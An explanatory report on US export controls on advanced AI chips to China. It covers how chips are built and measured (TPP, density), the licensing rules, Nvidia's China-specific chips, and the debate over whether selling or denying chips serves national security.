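# Export controls on advanced AI chips, and whether open chip designs help or hurt national security

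## What is an AI chip made of, and which parts can a government control?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs the best known, including the H100, which comes up throughout the debate over export controls. Google and AMD design others, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend. Training a large model takes thousands of such chips working together in a data centre for weeks or months. A country without enough of them will have trouble building the most capable models, and since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply for that reason.

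A government restricts AI chips through export controls, which are laws on what goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls on chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that advanced chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants to use AI models trained on these chips to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

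Anyone can download RISC-V, a processor specification, and use it without paying a fee, and some engineers publish complete circuit descriptions for others to copy. Whether this weakens export controls depends on what a chip consists of, because a government can stop physical goods at a port but may have no way to stop people from sharing files.

### The layers of a chip

| Layer | Who leads | What kind of thing it is |
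|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Nvidia and AMD write their own for AI chips; Intel and Arm dominate general-purpose processors | Document |
| Circuit description | Nvidia, AMD and Google; Huawei within China | Document |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Program, sold under licence |
| Physical layout | The chip's designer, working to the foundry's rules | Document, tied to one foundry's process |
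| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Machine |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung and Intel; SMIC within China | Factory, turning out physical goods |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Physical good |
| Packaging | TSMC, with ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) | Physical good |
| Programmers' software | Nvidia, with CUDA | Program, free to download |

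An instruction set is the list of commands that software can give a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. It defines what each command does, and the chip's designer decides how the circuits carry it out. Specialised AI chips typically use an instruction set that their maker wrote, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Designers of general-purpose processors, the CPUs in phones and laptops, usually license one from Intel or the British company Arm. They can also use RISC-V, an instruction set that is free.

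Engineers then write the circuit description, which is text in a specialised programming language that lays out the arithmetic units, the small stores of memory beside them and the connections between them. Most of the invention happens at this stage. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says American designers lead the world in performance, energy efficiency and market share. But their designs are files, and anyone who obtained Nvidia's could copy them in minutes, so Nvidia keeps them secret.

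Design software turns those files into a physical layout, which gives the exact position of every transistor and wire. A layout suits one process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres) at one foundry. Moving it to another foundry means redoing much of the work, because each foundry has its own rules about details such as how close two wires can be. Design documents therefore become less useful to anyone without the right factory as they get closer to manufacture.

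Chip design software is easy to copy, but vendors lock it with licence keys and revise it for every new node, so a customer who loses access to updates gradually falls behind. The US government has tried to exploit this dependence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS told the vendors in 2025 that they needed permission to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. That same month, Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales of design tools, between 2015 and 2021, to a Chinese military university that BIS had blacklisted.

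Once the layout is finished, a foundry manufactures the chip. TSMC makes the H100 on a process it calls 4N. According to Nvidia (2024), the chip has 80 billion transistors. They sit on a single piece of silicon, or die, which Spheron, a cloud-computing vendor, lists at 814 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp. The foundry needs machines to print patterns this fine, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Nothing that can be downloaded replaces these machines. There are few enough of them to count, and they need spare parts and visits from engineers for as long as they run.

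American control over this stage is indirect. The United States designs the leading chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires, according to the White House (2026). To keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, it had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make many of them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits next to the processor die. A fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and HBM shortens the wait. The H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same processor die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. The H100 has five HBM stacks, while the H200 has six of a newer type, and this difference alone makes the H200 better at running models.

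Packaging joins the die and the memory stacks on a common base with very short, dense wiring. Packaging capacity is now so scarce that, as IFP points out, successive generations of Nvidia chips compete for it and for the same memory. Packaging also offers a partial way around the controls, since a firm without access to the newest process nodes can group several older chips in one package.

The last layer is the software that programmers use. Nvidia's is CUDA, a set of tools and ready-made routines that researchers have built on since 2007. Anyone can download it free, but it is little use without an Nvidia chip. A rival's chip may match the specifications of Nvidia's and still sell badly because customers would have to rewrite and retest their programs.

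US controls have therefore applied mostly to the goods and the machines. The Congressional Research Service listed open-source technology among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to China in September 2025.

### Three meanings of "open"

People who argue about open chips often have different things in mind, and the differences matter a good deal for security.

An open instruction set is a specification that anyone may use, and RISC-V is the main example. It lists commands but includes no circuit that can carry them out. Firms use the same specification for everything from simple controllers to complex processors. A processor's speed comes from the firm's own work, which it need not share. CSIS stresses that the standard contains no sensitive intellectual property and that contributors don't have to reveal any.

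An open design is a published circuit description that others may copy and change. The University of California, Berkeley, has released one for a RISC-V processor called Rocket, and Nvidia published one for a small AI accelerator, NVDLA, in 2017. An open design provides engineering work that an instruction set does not. Anyone who downloads it still needs design software, a foundry and, for an advanced AI chip, HBM and packaging.

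A chip can have one kind of openness without the other. Most companies that sell RISC-V processors keep their circuits secret, and NVDLA does not use RISC-V's commands.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, was sold in ordinary shops, although its circuits are secret and its instruction set belongs to Nvidia. The buyer gets computing power but learns almost nothing about how to make such a chip. Export controls were designed for this kind of sale, and the RTX 4090 was fast enough to fall under them.

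### Licences, lists and foreign factories

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, which includes AI chips under the code 3A090. A seller must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to certain destinations. Officials normally grant the application under a presumption of approval and refuse it under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review has no presumption either way. BIS (2026) moved chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, if the applicant meets certain conditions.

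The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and sometimes just addresses that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved. BIS states in each entry which items need a licence and how it will judge applications. The requirement can cover goods that the same seller could ship to an unlisted firm without a licence.

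Names are easy to change, though. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and Honor, which BIS did not list, went back to dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the list's restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed firms. It then suspended the rule, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

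Both tools would miss most AI chips if they covered only goods leaving American soil, since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them to chips made abroad. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), such a chip can come under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology. For AI chips, the item must also be of a controlled type. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the version of the rule now in force applies to destinations worldwide.

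The United States can control AI chips made abroad because practically every advanced foundry relies on American machines. Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI chip from a foundry in Taiwan that etches and inspects its wafers with machines from Applied Materials and KLA. The chip is subject to US rules even if no American company is a party to the deal and the chip never passes through an American port. Whether a chip subject to the rules needs a US licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. In this case, the foundry needs one to deliver the chip if it is fast enough. Foreign firms have a strong reason to comply because the United States can cut off the parts and servicing that keep their production lines going.

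### How BIS measures a chip

All of this requires a test that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), starts from the calculation that AI models perform more than any other, which is to multiply two numbers and add a third:

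TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of these multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in binary digits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores.

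The formula multiplies speed by bit length because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and a maker could otherwise pick whichever speed suited it. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers often performs 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Both results come to 4,800, the main threshold. When the results differ, the highest one counts.

A chip's datasheet can list a higher speed than the one BIS counts. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion. That agrees with the figures that Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has compiled.

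| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about half | 2.9 |

The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and it exceeds the threshold so narrowly that BIS very probably set it with this chip in mind. The H20 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia made for China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed in trillions by its number of bits gives 2,368.

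The table's last column, density, is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. For the H100 that is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. If the rule limited only TPP, a designer could evade it by splitting one large chip into four small ones, each under 4,800, for the buyer to wire together. Small chips made with the same technology have the same density as the large one, so a density limit covers them too. The two thresholds coincide for a die almost the size of the H100's, since a chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of 5.92, the upper density limit, would measure 811 square millimetres. A designer can't lower the density by padding the package with cheap silicon from an old process, because BIS leaves such silicon out of the area.

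In the rule text the two measures combine as follows.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The upper category generally brings the stricter treatment. IFP describes the H100 as exceeding the thresholds by almost ten times, while the calculation above gives 3.3. Both figures are correct because they use different thresholds. The H100's TPP of 15,824 is 9.9 times 1,600, the lowest TPP in the table, and 3.3 times 4,800.

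Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded that limit by about 10 percent, so the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090D. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* lists its TPP as 4,707.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the limits more closely. Because it is a data-centre chip, it had to stay out of all four rows. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 that would have put it in the third row, and its density is 2.9, a little under the 3.2 for the fourth. Nvidia achieved this by using fewer of the processing cores on a full-sized die, which lowers the speed without changing the area. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described Nvidia at the time as perfectly straddling the line.

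It also found that one of the new chips for China, evidently the H20, was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip producing text one word at a time often spends longer fetching data than calculating, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, which may be a fair guide to its value for training a model but is a poor guide to its value for running one. BIS required a licence for the H20 in 2025 despite its low TPP. When it relaxed its policy on H200-class chips in January 2026, it set a ceiling on memory speed (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000).

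HBM sold on its own has a separate test: its bandwidth divided by its area, with a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each stack in an H100 supplies about 670 gigabytes per second from a little over 100 square millimetres, so it scores around 6. The test does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The processor's own score then determines whether the package is controlled.

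Any of these measures is harder for a foundry to apply than for a customs officer, because the foundry receives a layout rather than a finished product with a datasheet, and its customer may lie. BIS therefore makes the foundry treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. It can do so with a statement of the chip's TPP and density from a BIS-approved designer. In some cases, it can instead show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which it can estimate by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion, far too many to qualify. In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

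None of the measures so far covers a Chinese company that rents time on chips in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, addresses this by applying TPP to whole data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 758 H100s.

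## Why keep advanced chips and chip know-how from rivals?

The argument for keeping advanced chips from China has four steps:

1. The more computing power a country has, the more capable its AI models will be.
2. Capable models are useful to armies and intelligence agencies.
3. A handful of American and allied firms make inputs that China can't replace soon.
4. Withholding those inputs therefore buys time, which the United States can put to good use.

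The argument extends to know-how, since a China that could build the best chipmaking machines would no longer need to buy them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until it announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, accepts part of this argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the United States should always have the most computing power and the first pick of new chips. He still thinks the country should sell chips to China.

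### Computing power and AI capability

Before the controls were introduced, Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that researchers had worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, since the 1950s, but got limited results until they had faster computers and more data. It also pointed out that governments could use the chip supply chain to influence the technology.

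In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the fullest current case for denying chip technology to rivals. It attributes most past gains in AI capability to more computing power. It also argues that labs with more chips will tend to find more algorithmic improvements, because researchers find these by running experiments, which take chips. This is its answer to the common objection that Chinese labs will make up for a shortage of chips with cleverer algorithms.

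Huang told Patel almost the reverse. In his view, most advances came from algorithms, and China has half the world's AI researchers. He argued that older chips are good enough, and that China has so much energy that it can run more of them. He added that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power that China already has in abundance.

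The two positions differ mostly over how many Chinese chips can be made, because a lab can use two chips that each do half the work of an American one. The heads of Chinese labs have tended to name the shortage of computing power as their main constraint, which supports Anthropic's position. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage partly to a lack of capital, especially at startups, so some of it would remain even if the controls ended.

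Huang also argued that China has already passed whatever threshold of computing power people worry about. Patel replied that there is no such threshold, because any additional chips help a lab train a better model or run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel's argument is stronger, because the number of copies China can run matters even if it can already build a dangerous model.

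### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Most of the public evidence on military use comes from tenders, in which People's Liberation Army (PLA) units invite companies to supply goods or services. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 that concern command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests for American chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. Another buyer wanted a server with H20s for simulations. In 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could offer Nvidia's V100 or A100.

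WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has the largest count. WireScreen, a corporate intelligence firm, collected more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific chip, with the A100 appearing in 177 and the H100 in 58. One cyber unit required its new servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The biggest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015.

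WireScreen's evidence does not fully support its title. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military. A tender is only a request, and even a signed contract can fall through. Some of the records also date from before the controls, when the purchases were legal. Similarly, The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China had won bids to supply Entity List organisations with military ties, but not every deal could be shown to include Nvidia products.

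In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the Washington research group C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted American chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The group argues that the buyers' academic status helped justify the imports and hid ties to military and intelligence bodies.

Nvidia disputes this. Its spokesman told The New York Times that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*, Huang argues that no army would build on a rival's technology because the rival could cut it off. McFaul and Bresnick concede that many tenders require domestic technology and that they can't measure how much American hardware the PLA uses. But the tenders do show that the PLA has some interest in Nvidia's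 chips.

The number of chips requested is often small. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers, wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so they fit in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s. The sixteen chips have a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2 percent of the level at which the remote-access rule applies to a data centre. Even very good enforcement probably could not stop a determined army from obtaining a few dozen chips.

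Chip controls are therefore a poor way to deny the PLA hardware for small jobs. They may do more to limit the quality of the models it uses, since China's commercial labs need thousands of chips to train them. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units asking for DeepSeek's models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles, analyse flight paths, and automate attacks on a cyber training range. If the controls slow DeepSeek, the models available to the PLA will also improve more slowly.

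But denying a rival chips doesn't stop its army from using models from elsewhere. The laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model, for example, was probably the one DeepSeek built on Llama, which the American company Meta gives away.

### Separating military from civilian use

Because China's army gets its models from commercial labs, the controls also have to affect those labs and their civilian customers. Critics object that this turns a security measure into an attempt to hold back a whole economy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that a concern about the misuse of AI in general became a policy of slowing China down, for fear that it would gain "unspecified advantages". Huang told Patel that the same logic would justify restricting microprocessors, memory or even electricity. Patel replied that the United States already restricts the technology for making advanced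 memory.

Supporters reply that a narrower control would fail. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studies how the PLA draws on civilian AI, and procurement records contain examples. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded Paratera, a commercial provider, a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time. The chips are in an ordinary Chinese data centre, and the army uses them over the network. An exporter could not have detected this by checking who was buying the chips. Other units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic.

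Officials can separate some civilian uses of AI from military ones. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for a customer, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. General models are harder to exempt than software with a single, well-defined task, because a model that can fix a bank's code can also search it for security flaws. Critics are right that the controls burden Chinese civilians, but nobody has described a version that would spare civilians and still slow the labs that supply the army.

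### How much time can denial buy?

China will probably learn to make the chips it can't buy, but it's unclear when. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that its chipmakers still lack extreme ultraviolet machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Huang expects them to keep advancing. Patel, arguing the other side, also assumed that China would eventually out-manufacture everybody, and based his argument on "a few critical years".

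The main precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its lists included computers and the equipment to make chips. The Soviet Union responded by copying IBM's System/360, which reached American customers in 1965, for the standard line of mainframes it introduced in the early 1970s. It also bought and stole a great deal of technology. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it advanced milling equipment for submarine propellers, a sale the allies discovered only years later.

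Historians tend to conclude that CoCom's controls leaked constantly but still helped keep the Soviet Union behind. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying kept Soviet engineers behind, because the Americans had moved on by the time a copy worked. Central planning would have held them back anyway, so nobody can say how much of the lag CoCom caused. Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), blames some of CoCom's weaker periods on Washington, which sought exceptions for its own exporters while asking its allies to keep to the rules. China is also harder to hold back than the Soviet Union was, because it has a large commercial electronics industry and customers all over the world.

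A lead over rivals is only valuable if somebody uses it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners first in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable model. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Even a lead of a few months was clearly useful for defense in this case.

### Self-improving AI and the value of a short lead

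A newer argument is that those months matter far more because labs now use AI to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. At the extreme, models would build their successors without human help. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, this is not yet possible but may be near.

A short lead could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If faster research makes capability double every two months, the same six-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

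Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a lead so that the United States can slow down. In February 2025 he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the country were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety. By September 2026 he thought this was urgent. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI development at home and reaffirms his support for export controls on China. The two proposals depend on each other, because a country that is six months ahead and slows down for a year will fall behind unless its rival slows too. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, along with measures against copying,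 could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

This works only if AI self-improvement compounds strongly enough to widen the leader's advantage. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question is whether that happens or the effects arrive gradually. The follower must also be unable to copy the leader. By Anthropic's own account, Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, and chip controls only partly address that.

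Finally, the argument for controls depends on a lead in AI models becoming a lead in security. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that this has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in AI would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count, and how China would react to an American attempt to get far ahead. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. Amodei's plan to use part of the lead to work on safety partly addresses this concern about control, but not Bauschard's other questions.

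### The case for selling

Huang would instead keep China dependent on American chips. He told Patel that about half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that they tend to stay with the chips they know, as Intel's and Arm's customers have, because switching means rewriting software. China also publishes more open AI models than any other country. If its labs tune those models for Huawei's chips, buyers in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia will have a reason to buy those chips too. Huang would keep the newest products for American customers and compete for the rest of the market.

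Patel doubted that sales create this kind of loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold good products in China for years, and Chinese firms now make formidable electric cars and phones. He also noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answered that switching computing platforms is harder than switching cars and takes a lot of work. That is true for a small developer, but a national champion with government backing has the resources to do it.

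The argument has a deeper problem. Huang says the PLA avoids American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to its whole AI industry, and has begun to. McFaul and Bresnick report recent Chinese guidance meant to limit labs' use of foreign chips. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington is prepared to stop sales, and every threat to do so gives Chinese firms another reason to stop buying American chips.

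Huang's side would have to show that Chinese firms would buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. If those firms are so short of computing power that they buy everything both companies can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's total and Huawei loses no sales. Huang's side would also have to show that the leverage outweighs whatever Chinese labs and the PLA do with the chips in the meantime.

Renting fits the dependence argument better than selling, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Rhodium Group estimated that if Chinese firms rented from large American cloud companies, the United States would have seven times China's computing power in 2027, but only three to five times as much by 2030. Under strict enforcement, it would have twelve times as much in 2027 and five to seventeen times as much in 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China could make for itself.

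## What do the US rules restrict, and how did they reach this point?

The United States now requires licences for AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking machines bound for China. It also requires licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built up these rules over four years, partly because Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just inside the limits. Since 2025 the government has also bargained over access to chips, so it has sometimes loosened the rules as well as tightened them.

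### The 2022 rule and the A800

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a regulation. The general rule followed on 7 October 2022 and covered chips that had both a speed equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because training splits a model across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

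A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one specification. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for China, an A100 with slower links but the same TPP. In March 2023 it did the same with the H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
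| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed; realistic to get one only since January 2026 |

Slow links make a large training run less efficient, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Chinese internet companies also stocked up while the rules allowed it. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that they had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips.

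The 2022 rule also required licences for American machines going to Chinese plants that could make advanced chips, and it barred American citizens from helping those plants without permission. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in the summer of 2023.

### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the link speed test and adopted the thresholds for TPP and performance density that are still in force, which covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP is just under the new limit. The H20 also had the H100's full link speed, since the rules no longer restricted it.

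The same rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. As BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains, since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country, such as Malaysia. The same requirement applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also began requiring licences for several dozen other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, where it feared buyers would pass chips on.

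But a Chinese company could still rent advanced chips remotely. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian firm, for example, could legally buy H100s and let a lab in Beijing rent them over the internet.

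### Memory, machines and the rest of the world

By late 2024 Huawei was selling its own AI chips, and BIS moved to restrict what Huawei needed to make them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on memory and chipmaking equipment that December. HBM was the most important addition, because South Korean firms make most of it and had been free to sell it to China. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip plants. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rule still allows limited exports to less advanced plants under strict conditions, and it gives exporters eight new "red flags", warning signs that require them to investigate a customer before shipping. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium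 and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons.

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for AI chips to the whole world but let eighteen close allies and partners buy almost freely. Most other countries each got a quota for 2025 to 2027 with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from buying the chips. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models. That same week, BIS issued a separate rule that required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was controlled.

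The reasoning behind the quotas was that chips can reach China through almost any country, so restricting only some countries would send the chips through others. But the quotas also subjected friendly governments to a limit set in Washington. The American chip industry also objected. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) complained that the rule covered a vast array of mainstream products, regardless of how buyers used them or how few they bought. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

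This left some exporters unsure whether an older licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the regulations. BIS confirmed that it did only on 31 May 2026, a year later. BIS also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July, during trade talks with Beijing, the government reversed course and promised to grant licences. President Trump said in August that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since Congress has forbidden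 fees for export licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The legal question had little practical effect, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200 instead, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An application gets a case-by-case review, rather than a presumed refusal, if the chip is already on sale in the United States, stays below the ceilings on TPP and memory speed, and comes with a set of certifications from the exporter. The main ones are:

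- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the sale will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer is not a prohibited or military user, and will screen its own customers so that prohibited organisations can't use the chips over a network.
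- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips match the application.

A list sent to BIS must also include the buyer's remote customers in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, but some depend on a Chinese company policing its own customers inside China, where American officials have little power to check.

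The testing requirement also lets the government collect its share as an import duty, which probably avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the relaxed policy covers only chips shipped from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring them into the country first. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

Oddly, under the policy BIS also reviews a Chinese company's request for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data centre in Beijing, but presumes denial if the company wants to own the same chips in Singapore.

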